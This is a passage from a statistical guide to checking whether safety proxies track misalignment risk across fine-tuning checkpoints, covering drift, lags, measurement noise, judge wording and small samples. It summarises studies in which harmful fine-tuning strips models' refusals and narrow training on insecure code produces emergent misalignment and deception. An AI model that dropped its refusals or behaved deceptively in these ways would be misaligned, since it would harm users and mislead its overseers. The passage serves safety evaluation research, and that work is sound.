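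Other evidence in the study is better. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single harmful example, its logit score fell sharply, but on a single benign example it stayed fairly stable, so the score does not fall with just any training. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 switched their typical first word from "I" to "Sure" within 10 to 15 steps, while Llama-2 took 20 to 25. If proxy and risk depended only on the step count, every model would switch at the same step.

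An analyst can check for this by pairing the proxy curve from one run with the risk curve from another. If the mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as the matched ones, the matched correlation is not evidence of a link specific to the run.

Hu and colleagues' filter, which removes the examples whose training gradient would lower the logit score most, provides further evidence. When 100 of the 1,100 training examples were explicitly harmful, attack success after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B was 98% without the filter and 1% with it. Drift with training step can't explain that difference. Even when every harmful answer in the training data began with "I can help with this", the filter cut attack success from 100% to 7%.

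However, the proxy and the risk measure are closely related. The proxy depends on whether an answer starts like a refusal, and the risk measure counts answers that contain no refusal phrase. The curves therefore support using the logit score as a stand-in for refusal during harmful fine-tuning, but they provide much less evidence about risks such as deception, where a dangerous answer may not look like compliance.

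### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add training step to the regression. This removes a linear trend, but it also removes most of the proxy's variation if the proxy mainly drifts. In the five-checkpoint run, the proxy's sum of squares drops from 170 to 10, so for the same residual scatter the slope's standard error is about four times as large. A straight line also fits poorly when the score stays flat, falls quickly and flattens out again, as in a model that stops refusing. A curve fits better but removes even more of the proxy's variation.

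*First differences* replace each score with its change since the previous checkpoint. In a simulation by Granger and Newbold, differencing cut the false positive rate for a pair of random walks from 76% to 8%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock that explained 99% of the variance in levels, but none of it when the regression used changes instead.

In the invented run, the proxy changes by 7, 2, 2 and 7 and the risk by 0, 2, 4 and 6. Regressing the risk changes on the proxy changes gives a slope of zero with an intercept and 0.51 without one. The intercept is needed because a steady drift in the original series becomes a constant in the changes.

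Differencing loses one checkpoint per run and magnifies evaluation noise, because each change contains the errors of two scores. It can also overcorrect. When Granger and Newbold added independent noise to their random walks, which makes them more like checkpoint scores, tests on the changes gave false positives about twice as often as they should. They recommend fitting both the levels and the changes, then interpreting the results together. This is good advice for a safety proxy, because a slope that holds in both is much harder to dismiss.

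A third option keeps the levels and models the residuals. With *AR(1)* residuals, short for first-order autoregressive, each residual is a fraction of the previous one plus something new:

$$e_t = \rho\,e_{t-1} + w_t.$$

A random intercept for each run makes every pair of checkpoints in that run equally correlated, however far apart they are, so it does not capture correlation that weakens with distance. With AR(1) residuals, the correlations between residuals one, two and three checkpoints apart are $\rho$, $\rho^2$ and $\rho^3$.

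The main drawback of AR(1) residuals is that $\rho$ is hard to estimate from short runs, though estimating one shared value from many runs helps. AR(1) residuals also don't reliably remove a shared trend. If the proxy's slope can account for the drift, the residuals may show no sign of a problem. *Self-compassion influences PTSD symptoms in the process of change*, a study of patients measured weekly during therapy, first chose the random effects, then tested whether AR(1) residuals improved the fit. It also tried a *Toeplitz* structure, which has a separate correlation for each lag between measurements and so needs many more parameters.

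AR(1) assumes the same correlation between any two consecutive checkpoints, however many steps separate them. If a run has checkpoints at steps 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, AR(1) treats the gap of 10 steps and the gap of 80 as equal. The alternative is a correlation that decays with the number of steps between checkpoints, $\rho^{|s-t|}$ for steps $s$ and $t$. If the correlation is 0.8 for checkpoints 10 steps apart, it is 0.64 at 20 steps and 0.17 at 80.

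The package lme4 has no option for correlated residuals in its linear models, but nlme, an older R package, does:

`lme(risk ~ model_mean + run_dev + ckpt_dev + step, random = list(model = ~ ckpt_dev, run = ~ 1), correlation = corCAR1(form = ~ step | model/run), data = d)`

If a network changes mostly early in fine-tuning, the logarithm of the step may be a better measure of the distance between checkpoints than the step itself. Checkpoints saved at doubling steps are evenly spaced on that scale, so the analyst can use the ordinary AR(1).

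Lagged models use the previous checkpoint to predict the next:

$$y_t = \alpha_r + \rho\,y_{t-1} + \beta\,x_{t-1} + w_t,$$

where $\alpha_r$ is a constant for the run. This is the closest of these regressions to what someone monitoring a run wants to know, namely whether the proxy adds anything to a forecast once the current risk is known. Unfortunately, short runs bias it. The constant $\alpha_r$ comes from the same few checkpoints as the lagged risk, and this pulls the estimate of $\rho$ down by roughly $(1+\rho)/(T-1)$ for $T$ checkpoints. For 13 checkpoints and a true coefficient of 0.8, this *Nickell bias*, named after the economist Stephen Nickell, is about −0.15, so the estimate would centre on 0.65.

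The bias shrinks only with longer runs, not with more of them. It also affects the proxy's slope. If proxy and risk rise together, the regression wrongly attributes some of the persistence in risk to the lagged proxy. If the lagged risk rises by half a percentage point per point of lagged proxy, a useless proxy would get a slope of about 0.075. An analyst can estimate the size of this false slope by simulating runs of the same length with $\beta = 0$.

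### Whether to remove the trend

Another account would produce exactly the same five-checkpoint table. Suppose training steadily strengthens some harmful disposition, from 12 to 28 in steps of 4. The proxy measures the disposition with a little error, and risk rises by 0.75 percentage points for each point of the disposition, also with a little error. In this case the shared trend reflects a real relationship between proxy and risk, and removing it leaves only the errors, which are unrelated. The slope after detrending would be zero, and the analyst would discard a good proxy.

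Psychologists have disagreed about whether to remove trends from repeated measurements of people. Curran and Bauer argued in 2011 that subtracting a person's mean fails to isolate the within-person relation when the predictor has a trend, and they recommended removing the trend too. Wang and Maxwell answered in 2015 that detrending is not always right, and that the choice depends on whether the trend is part of the process under study. Their point matters a great deal for safety proxies because fine-tuning changes a model mostly by moving it steadily in one direction. If training raises the risk through what the proxy measures, most of the evidence is in the trend, and detrending would remove it.

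A middle course is to keep the trend as a predictor of its own. *Moderation of the Association Between Chronic Medical Conditions and Functional Limitations* regressed each predictor on time. It then used each person's fitted rate of change and the leftover deviations as separate measures. For checkpoints, this divides the departure from the run's mean once more:

$$x_{rt} - \bar x_r = g_r\,(t-\bar t) + d_{rt},$$

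with $g_r$ for the run's rate of drift and $d_{rt}$ for the deviation from its trend. The two parts can have different slopes. The deviations show whether the proxy catches short-term changes. The drift rates show whether risk rises faster in runs where the proxy rises faster, and for that question each run counts only once, however many checkpoints it has.

Runs on harmless data can show which of the two explanations of the invented run is right. The next table adds one such run, in which the risk stays at 2%, and gives the proxy's slope over both runs.

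| Proxy in the harmless run | No trend term | One trend shared by both runs | Separate trend for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 throughout | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the first row, the proxy rises under any training, and the shared trend correctly removes the apparent relation. In the second row, the proxy rises only when the training is harmful, and the shared trend leaves nearly all of the slope. A separate trend for each run gives a slope of zero in both rows, so it doesn't distinguish a useless proxy from a useful one.

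It therefore makes sense to start with a trend shared by all runs and to report the result with separate trends beside it. *Teaching Longitudinal Linear Mixed Models End-to-End* (Adetunji, 2025) uses separate trends because its purpose is to compare them. Its 31 mice, weighed weekly for 12 weeks, gained about 0.34 grams a week in two groups and 2.07 in the third. But in a proxy study, giving harmful and harmless runs their own trends would remove the contrast that the harmless runs are meant to provide.

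*The Hitchhiker's guide to longitudinal models* also suggests that if a predictor changes systematically over time, or if predictor and outcome affect each other, it may be better to treat both as outcomes in one larger regression. This suits checkpoints, since training produces both the proxy and the risk. The analyst can then estimate how the drift rates of proxy and risk correlate across runs and how their deviations correlate within runs, but estimating the correlation across runs requires far more runs than most studies have.

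### Delays and thresholds

All of this assumes that risk responds to the proxy linearly and at the same step. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give reason to doubt it. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. They used two random seeds, but one model has results for only one seed. Each run lasted about 40 steps, with a checkpoint roughly every five. They graded 720 sentence completions per evaluation on a scale from 0 to 10 and measured misalignment as the difference between the secure and insecure versions. Comparing the two versions at the same step also removes any drift common to both kinds of training.

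Across models, size had a correlation of 0.67 with the final difference. This figure includes a thirteenth model, GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation could be due to the two largest effects. Size might help someone decide which models to monitor, but it would not help them decide when to stop a run.

Only seven of the 23 runs on insecure code ended with significant misalignment. For these seven, Schreiber and Goldstein worked back from the final checkpoint until they reached one that did not differ significantly from the control.

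| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment | Share of task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Part of this delay may be in detection, because a difference can exist before it reaches significance. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended its other run with a difference of 1.34 points, larger than Qwen3-235B's significant 1.02, but the result was too noisy to be significant. The exact figure of 93% is less reliable than the general finding that misalignment appeared late. That finding seems sound for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the difference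 stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

Suppose someone used task progress as a proxy for misalignment. An invented run with the same pattern shows how a same-step slope would fail.

| Step | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task learned (%) | 40 | 80 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misaligned answers (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

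The same-step slope is 0.20 and the correlation is 0.37. The fitted line predicts that risk rises by 12 points between steps 5 and 20 and then stays flat, but the actual risk doesn't change between those steps and climbs to 30% afterwards. Correcting for drift makes the estimates more misleading. Adding a term for training step gives a slope of −0.31, and the correlation between first differences is −0.54, which wrongly suggests that learning the task made the model safer. In the real runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found an average correlation of 0.07 between task progress and misalignment.

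In the invented run, risk has a correlation of 0.93 with the proxy from four checkpoints earlier. But that lag leaves only four pairs, and trying every possible lag will produce a strong correlation in many unrelated series. The analyst should fix the lag in advance, or choose it on some runs and test it on others.

A fixed lag may not exist. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment until step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, misalignment appeared within the first few steps, on average after 38.6% of the fall in training loss. This isn't quite the same measure as the 93%, which comes from a test of the task itself, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. A delay estimated on insecure code would therefore have been falsely reassuring for the medical data.

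In their study, task progress correlated with the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, when both were measured at the same training steps. The correlation averaged 0.62 and was 0.89 in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. But these correlations are over about eight checkpoints, and both quantities change with training, so shared drift could account for much of them.

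When risk appears suddenly, it is often better to analyse times than scores. For each run, the analyst records the step at which the proxy crosses an alarm level and the step at which the risk becomes unacceptable. In the invented run, an alarm set at 95% of task learning goes off at step 15 and the risk passes 5% by step 30, which gives about 15 steps of warning. The analysis should also include runs that never become dangerous, because they show how often the alarm is false. If all 23 models in the insecure-code runs learned the task, an alarm based on task progress would have gone off in every run and been false in 16. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event, can include these runs without assuming when they would have become dangerous. Each run supplies at most one event, so the seven runs that did become dangerous would give only a very rough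 estimate of the typical delay.

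## Noisy scores and rates near zero

A proxy can follow risk closely during training and still show almost no within-model slope. This happens if noise in the proxy scores hides the small changes within one model, or if the risk is so close to 0% that a large relative change is small in percentage points.

### How noise flattens the within-model slope

Suppose the proxy is the percentage of 400 test prompts that a model answers badly. At a true rate of 20%, the observed percentage has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Suppose also that true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between models but only 2 points within one model.

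The *reliability* of a score is the share of its observed variance that is not noise:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{noise variance}}.$$

On average, random noise in a predictor multiplies its slope by the predictor's reliability, λ. Here λ is 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96, between models and 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, within them. If risk really rises by one point per point of proxy in both comparisons, the estimated slopes will be about 0.96 between models and 0.5 within them.

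Averaging each model's scores over several checkpoints widens this gap. *Conditioning on the pre-test versus gain score modeling* (2021), a paper on grouped test scores, shows that the reliability of a group's mean approaches 1 as the group grows, no matter how noisy the individual scores are. Saving more checkpoints therefore improves the estimate of the between-model slope but leaves the within-model slope just as flat.

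Noise in the risk measure is less harmful. It makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it, as *Beyond the Null Effect* (2026), a study of early-childhood classrooms, points out. It does weaken correlations, because noise in the two scores multiplies their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both scores have the reliabilities above, a perfect correlation would appear as 0.96 between models and 0.5 within them, which is a good reason to compare slopes as well as correlations.

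Political scientists have the same problem with countries, which differ a lot from each other and change slowly. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reliable Panel Regression*, gives a formula for the within-group reliability,

$$\lambda_W = \frac{\lambda - \text{ICC}}{1 - \text{ICC}},$$

where λ is the reliability over the whole data set and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of observed variance that lies between groups. In the example here, λ is 104/108 = 0.963 and the ICC is 100/108 = 0.926, which again gives 0.5. So a published reliability of 0.96 is no guarantee that a proxy is precise enough to monitor one model.

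A larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong slope. Rosenberg found that, across 243 simulated settings, the usual 95% intervals from fixed-effects regression contained the true slope 4.8% of the time. The within-between regression has the same problem, because its within slope comes from the same centered scores.

Removing a trend increases attenuation because it removes true variation and leaves the noise. In one of Rosenberg's data sets, the reliability of a national income measure falls from 0.97 overall to 0.90 after subtracting each country's average, and to 0.25 after also removing the changes common to all countries.

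However, random noise can't explain every low or negative slope. It shrinks a slope towards zero but does not reverse its sign, so it could not turn a positive within-model slope into a clearly negative one. A reliability of 0.5 would reduce a slope of 1 to about 0.5, not 0.1.

### Measuring the noise and correcting for it

With 1,600 prompts instead of 400, the standard error falls to 1 point and the within-model reliability rises to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

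Using the same prompts at every checkpoint can achieve as much without extra sampling. Suppose a quarter of the 400 prompts get a bad answer 80% of the time and the rest never do, so the overall rate is 20%. If each checkpoint gets new prompts, the standard error is 2 points, partly because the number of difficult prompts varies. With fixed prompts, only the answers vary, and the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.01, or 1 point. The fixed set may contain too many difficult prompts, but this error is roughly constant over the run and centering removes it. The slope then applies to that set of prompts, so a second set is worth trying on a few checkpoints.

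No simple formula gives the noise variance of an activation measure, but it can be estimated by scoring each checkpoint twice, on different prompts, and taking half the average squared difference between the two scores. If the estimate is 4 and the observed variance within models is 8, the reliability is (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. Averaging the two scores halves the noise variance to 2, which raises the reliability to 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67.

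The simplest correction divides the slope by the reliability, which here turns 0.5 back into 1. The standard error must also be divided by the reliability, so the correction can't make an uncertain slope clear.

An *error-in-variables model* makes the correction inside the regression. It treats the true scores as unknown and adds an equation for the noise,

$$x_{ij} = x^*_{ij} + \text{noise}_{ij}, \qquad \text{noise}_{ij} \sim N(0, s_{ij}^2),$$

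where $x^*_{ij}$ is the true score and $s_{ij}$ the standard error of checkpoint $i$ of model $j$. The risk then depends on $x^*_{ij}$ instead of $x_{ij}$. This handles checkpoints with different numbers of prompts, which a single division cannot do properly, and brms can fit it.

*Beyond the Null Effect* uses a shortcut called regression calibration, which replaces each noisy score with the best estimate of its true value. In the example, this halves each score's distance from the model's average, which doubles the slope. Some attenuation may remain because the estimates are imperfect. The study calibrates only the predictor, since shrinking the outcome would pull the slope towards zero. For the same reason, an analyst should not partially pool the risk rates before entering them in the regression.

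*Variance as a predictor of health outcomes* (2022), a study of hormones and body fat, reports that if a regression contains two noisy proxies, the bias can go in either direction, depending on how their errors correlate. Two activation measures computed from the same prompts probably have correlated errors, so correcting each slope separately would be unreliable.

Group averages contain errors too. In 2008, the psychologist Oliver Lüdtke and colleagues proposed treating a group's mean as a *latent* (unobserved) quantity, which the regression estimates from the group's members. This makes little difference for models that are far apart, but runs of one model may be much closer together. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and 2 within them, the noise is 2 points, and each run has three checkpoints. The observed run averages then have a variance of 4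 + (4 + 4)/3 = 6.67, of which only 4 reflects lasting differences between runs. If the true slope is +1 between runs and −0.5 between checkpoints, the observed averages would give a between-run slope of

$$\frac{4\times 1 + 1.33\times(-0.5)}{6.67} = 0.5,$$

or half its true value. A latent mean corrects this if the three checkpoints are a sample from a longer run. If the analyst only wants to describe those three checkpoints, their average needs correcting only for measurement noise. With few runs, the latent estimate can also be so unstable that the simple average is the better choice.

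Rosenberg recommends reporting a range of plausible slopes instead of one corrected value. In the main example, on bureaucratic quality and economic growth, the within-country slope is 0.153 and not statistically significant. If overall reliability is 0.85, within-country reliability is 0.33 and the corrected slope is 0.458. Rosenberg reports a range from 0.184 to 0.458, and argues that the original result is therefore not evidence that there is no effect. But 0.184 is the pooled slope, and without it the corrected slope would be as uncertain as the original one. A proxy study can't use the pooled slope this way, because that would assume the within-model relation resembles the pooled one, which the study is meant to test.

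### When proxy and risk share their errors

Noise can also make a useless proxy look useful. If both scores come from the same answers or the same judge, an accident that raises one may raise the other. The estimated within-model slope is then roughly

$$\frac{\beta_W \times \text{true variance} + \text{error covariance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{noise variance}}.$$

Suppose the true within-model slope is zero, the risk measure is as noisy as the proxy, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The error covariance is then 2, and the estimated slope is 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25. The same shared errors would add only 2/104, or about 0.02, to the between-model slope. Shared errors therefore bias the within-model slope more, and researchers validating the proxy could mistake this bias for evidence that it works as a monitor.

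Using separate prompts and answers for the proxy and the risk solves most of this. An analyst can measure the proxy on half the prompts and the risk on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two slopes. If both scores need a judge, each should have a different one. Even weakly correlated errors can matter. In the bureaucracy example, Rosenberg's conclusion would fail if errors in the bureaucracy index correlated with growth at more than about 0.15.

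### Keeping the judge fixed

A change of judge partway through a run can look like a change in risk. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Six models gave one answer to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded all the answers under 12 instructions. The instructions shared one definition of harm but differed in wording, in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, and in whether it had to assess an answer claim by claim.

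DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the answers and the judge model stayed the same. Rewording alone, with the same persona and procedure, moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. A developer who changed the wording halfway through a fine-tuning run could therefore see a jump ten times as large as the 2-point movement within models in the earlier example.

Copyright requests account for much of this instability. Their harmful rate moved by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. A risk measure that excludes them would probably be steadier. Without human labels, Zhang couldn't determine which wording is most accurate. For a within-model slope, consistency matters more than accuracy, because centering removes any error that is constant over the run.

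Adding a constant for each judge to the regression doesn't fully correct for a change in wording, because new wording doesn't affect all models equally. One rewording raised DeepSeek V3's rate from 21.1% to 35.1% but lowered MiniMax M2's from 4.2% to 2.1%. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, includes an interaction between judge and model for such cases. Estimating this interaction requires both judges to grade some of the same answers from each model.

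A simpler option is to save every answer and regrade the whole series with one judge. The analyst should also keep the judge's version fixed, since a provider may update a model without changing its name. Even then, the judge's errors may change as the answers change. Judges often prefer longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues add answer length as a predictor to detect this. If fine-tuning gradually lengthens the answers, the analyst should also add length to the regression or have human graders check answers from the start and end of the run.

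### Why slopes shrink at low rates

A straight-line regression assumes that each extra unit of the proxy adds the same number of percentage points to the risk at any level, which is unrealistic near 0%. Logistic regression instead fits a straight line to the *log-odds*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate. With a slope of *b* on this scale, the rate changes by about *b* × *p*(1 − *p*) per unit of the proxy. If the slope is 1, the rate therefore changes by about 25 percentage points per unit when it is 50%, but by only about 2 when it is 2%.

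The three invented models below all have a logistic slope of 1. The middle columns give the percentage of misaligned answers at three values of the proxy.

| Model | Proxy 1 below its average | Proxy at its average | Proxy 1 above its average | Straight-line slope (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 50 | 73 | 23 |
| B | 8 | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| C | 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The odds of misalignment multiply by the same factor in every model. Straight lines fitted to the rates would still give a slope spread of about 11 points, only because the base rates differ, and would make the proxy seem almost useless for model C.

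A *binomial multilevel model* applies the logistic scale to counts. With $k_{ij}$ misaligned answers out of $n_{ij}$, it is

$$k_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{ij}, p_{ij}),$$

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_B\,\bar x_j + (\beta_W + u_{1j})(x_{ij}-\bar x_j) + u_{0j} + c_{ij}.$$

In lme4, with one row per checkpoint, the code is

`glmer(cbind(misaligned, prompts - misaligned) ~ model_mean + ckpt_dev + (1 + ckpt_dev | model) + (1 | checkpoint), family = binomial, data = d)`

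The regression includes the terms for runs as before. The counts give more weight to a checkpoint with 1,600 prompts than to one with 100. The term $c_{ij}$, coded as `(1 | checkpoint)`, allows checkpoints to differ for reasons other than the proxy and chance. Without it, the regression would treat 400 answers from one checkpoint as 400 independent pieces of evidence about the slope, and the standard error would be far too small.

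The analyst should report predicted rates at each model's own base rate as well as results on the logistic scale, because someone deciding whether to stop a run needs to know whether the risk will be 3% or 30%. If the slopes differ in percentage points but not in log-odds, different base rates are enough to explain the difference. If they differ on both scales, the proxy probably does track risk better in some models than in others.

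### Models that never fail

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models with access to office tools harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out female job candidates. Each model was tested on about 6,480 combinations of request, language, social pressure and system prompt. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) never took a harmful action, and the highest rate was 46% of trials.

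Bonás and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a separate constant for each model. For a model with no failures, a lower constant always fits slightly better, so the estimate diverges to minus infinity, a problem called *separation*. They left out the three models with no failures, which reduced the data to 174,928 trials from 27 models. This did not distort the estimated effects, because a record with no failures is compatible with any slope, but the results exclude the three safest models on the benchmark.

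The main estimate also shows that logistic slopes are hard to compare. Within models, a neutral system prompt without the instructions to refuse unethical requests multiplied the odds of harmful action by 11.5. The pooled rates were 2.76% with those instructions and 13.64% without them, which gives an odds ratio of about 5.6. Confounding can't explain the difference between the two odds ratios, because every model received both prompts equally often. Averaging over models with very different rates flattens the logistic curve, so a slope from pooled data will usually be closer to zero than the slope within each model.

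Random intercepts allow a model that never fails to stay in the analysis, because the distribution over models keeps its estimate finite. But its slope comes almost entirely from the other models through partial pooling, so the analyst should report that this model provides no evidence about the proxy.

Separation can affect the proxy's slope too. If every checkpoint with a proxy score above 20 gives some misaligned answers and no other checkpoint gives any, the fit may keep improving as the curve gets steeper. The slope estimate stays finite if the analyst adds a penalty on extreme estimates, such as David Firth's, or a Bayesian prior that makes huge slopes unlikely. The size of the estimate then depends partly on that penalty or prior, so the analyst should try more than one.

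A common trick is to add half a failure and half a success to each count before taking log-odds. This gives −5.3 for no failures in 100 prompts and −6.7 for none in 400, so a model could appear safer just because the test used more prompts.

A model can pass a test with zero failures and still carry some risk. A model with a true rate of 0.1% will give no misaligned answers in 400 prompts about two-thirds of the time. Using more prompts makes rare failures easier to detect, but a harder test may help more. Under Lumen-bench's ethical prompt, 12 of the 30 models had the same harmful rate in Hindi as in English, mostly because both rates were zero. Under the neutral prompt, which is the harder test, only four did. The harder test measures a somewhat different risk, so the analyst has to decide whether that risk is still the relevant one.

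### Correcting for headroom

A rate can also be too high to rise much further. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They compared each result with the original model on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Because the original rates differed widely, they divided each change by the headroom, the distance from the original rate to 100%:

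$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time. The correction matters most for deception, where the original rates ran from 40% to 70%. Gemma-4-31B started at 70%, and its average rise of 12.3 points became a corrected shift of 0.425. When the eight models are ranked by size of change, the correction moves Gemma-4-31B from seventh to fifth and Ministral-3-14B from third to first.

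Headroom correction barely changes a shift when the original rate is near zero, as it is for many safety measures. The models' original rates of hostility to humans were all below 1%, and Ministral-3-14B's shift on that behaviour is 0.462 with or without the correction. A rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from 50% to 51% both give a corrected shift of about 0.02, but in log-odds the first rise is about 18 times as large as the second.

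The correction also can't strengthen a weak correlation between proxy and risk within one model. All of a model's checkpoints share the same starting rate, so the formula subtracts one constant and divides by another, which leaves the correlation and the sign of the slope unchanged. But the divisor differs between models, so each model's slope is rescaled by a different factor. For Gemma-4-31B's deception rate, the slope would become about 3.4 times as steep. This rescaling could create differences in slope between models where none existed.

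Errors grow by the same factor. Domingues and colleagues kept the same two judges and averaged their results, which is good practice for a series of checkpoints. On deception, however, the judges agreed only modestly with human labels, scoring 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are based on only 14 to 32 labelled answers per behaviour. The published results include the original rates and the uncorrected changes, so readers can check whether a difference between two models remains without the correction.

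## Working with few models and few runs

Studies that follow models through training rarely cover more than a dozen. Such small samples make it hard to estimate the average within-model slope precisely, and even harder to estimate how much the slope varies between models.

### More models or more checkpoints

Suppose that each of $J$ models has one run, with the same number of checkpoints and the same sum of squares $S$ of the proxy around the model's average. A model's estimated slope differs from the population average by a true departure, with variance $\tau^2$, and an independent estimation error, with variance $\sigma^2/S$, where $\sigma^2$ is the residual variance. The two variances add up, and averaging $J$ slopes divides the total by $J$:

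$$\text{Var}(\bar b) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/S}{J}.$$

If $\tau = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2/S = 0.1$ with ten checkpoints per model, the standard error of the average across five models is √(0.19/5) = 0.195. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, from the *t* distribution with $J-1$ = 4 *degrees of freedom* (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information about the scatter). The interval therefore extends 0.54 on either side of the estimate. The next table repeats this calculation for other numbers of models and adds the smallest correlation between model averages that reaches p < 0.05.

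| Models | Half-width, ten checkpoints each | Half-width, unlimited checkpoints | Smallest significant correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Ten models with ten checkpoints each give a narrower interval than five models with any number of checkpoints. This is true even though the comparison treats checkpoints as independent, which overstates how much extra checkpoints narrow the interval.

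Adding a model usually costs more than adding a checkpoint, so the best design depends on prices. If setting up a model costs as much as $k$ risk measurements, and $\sigma^2/S$ equals $v/n$ for $n$ checkpoints, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

$$n = \sqrt{k\,v/\tau^2}.$$

In the example, $v$ is 1, so if a new model takes as many resources as nine measurements, ten checkpoints per model is best. The formula leaves out the *t* multiplier, and including it would favour using more models.

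The between-model slope is estimated from only one average per model. If the true correlation between average proxy and average risk is 0.7, a study of five models will find a significant correlation only about a quarter of the time. With five models, a correlation must be at least 0.88 to be significant, so any significant result will exaggerate the true correlation.

### How little a few slopes reveal about the slope spread

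The five-slope example, with estimates from −0.1 to 0.9 and standard errors of 0.15, gave a slope spread τ of 0.37, but this estimate is very uncertain. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.64. Dividing that by the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, 11.14 and 0.48, gives a 95% interval for the total variance of 0.057 to 1.32. Subtracting the measurement variance of 0.0225 and taking square roots gives an interval for τ of about 0.19 to 1.14. If the true average slope is 0.40, about 2% of models have a negative slope at the lower end of this interval and 36% at the upper end.

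Measuring the five slopes perfectly would barely help, since the same estimate of 0.37 would then have an interval from 0.22 to 1.07. If the scatter stayed the same, having ten models would narrow the original interval to between 0.23 and 0.71, and having 30 would narrow it to between 0.28 and 0.52.

The estimate of τ can also be exactly zero. The usual calculation subtracts the measurement variance from the observed variance of the slopes. With few models, the observed variance is sometimes smaller than the measurement variance by chance, which makes the difference negative. A variance can't be negative, so the software reports zero and warns of a *singular fit*. With τ = 0.3 and σ²/S = 0.1, this happens in about 28% of studies with five models and 14% of studies with ten. *Comparison of Prior Setting Methods for Multilevel Model Effect Estimation* describes negative variance estimates in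 earlier simulations with ten groups.

When the fit is singular, the regression treats all models as having the same slope. In the five-model design, the interval's half-width then falls to about 0.28, when it should be 0.54. Such an interval contains the population average slope about 86% of the time instead of 95%.

Many analysts respond to the warning by removing the random slope, which makes matters worse. Hyun, Idu and colleagues (2026), in *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects*, simulated trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, then tested whether the treatment works differently in two groups of patients. Each clinic corresponds to a model, and the difference between its two patient groups corresponds to a slope. With 12 clinics whose slopes truly differed, between 1.7% and 23.6% of the fits were singular, depending on outcome type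 and clinic sizes.

| Analysis with 12 clinics | False positives (should be 5%) |
|---|---|
| Random slope kept, even if the fit is singular | 3.4% to 6.8% |
| Random slope removed after a singular fit | 4.4% to 14.4% |
| No random slope at all | 13.8% to 44.9% |

Hyun and colleagues recommend removing the random slope after a singular fit when the random effects are small. They base that advice on simulations with 50 and 100 clinics, and their results with 12 clinics are a reason not to follow it in a proxy study.

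They also reanalysed a real trial of a treatment programme for opioid addiction in 12 clinics. The programme's effect on emergency and hospital care differed significantly between men and women in a model without random slopes (p = 0.01), but not in a model with them (p = 0.64).

A singular fit can also miss real structure in other parts of the regression. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports that lme4 estimated both variance components as zero in a fit to simulated test questions. The regression therefore showed no similarity between questions from the same cluster, although the data had been simulated with that similarity.

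An analyst who gets a singular fit should report that the data can't determine τ, not that the slopes are equal. The two-stage analysis, which amounts to a *t* test on the separate slopes, is a good substitute for the regression's interval because it doesn't require estimating τ. It is exact if the slopes are normally distributed and equally precise.

### Standard errors for few models

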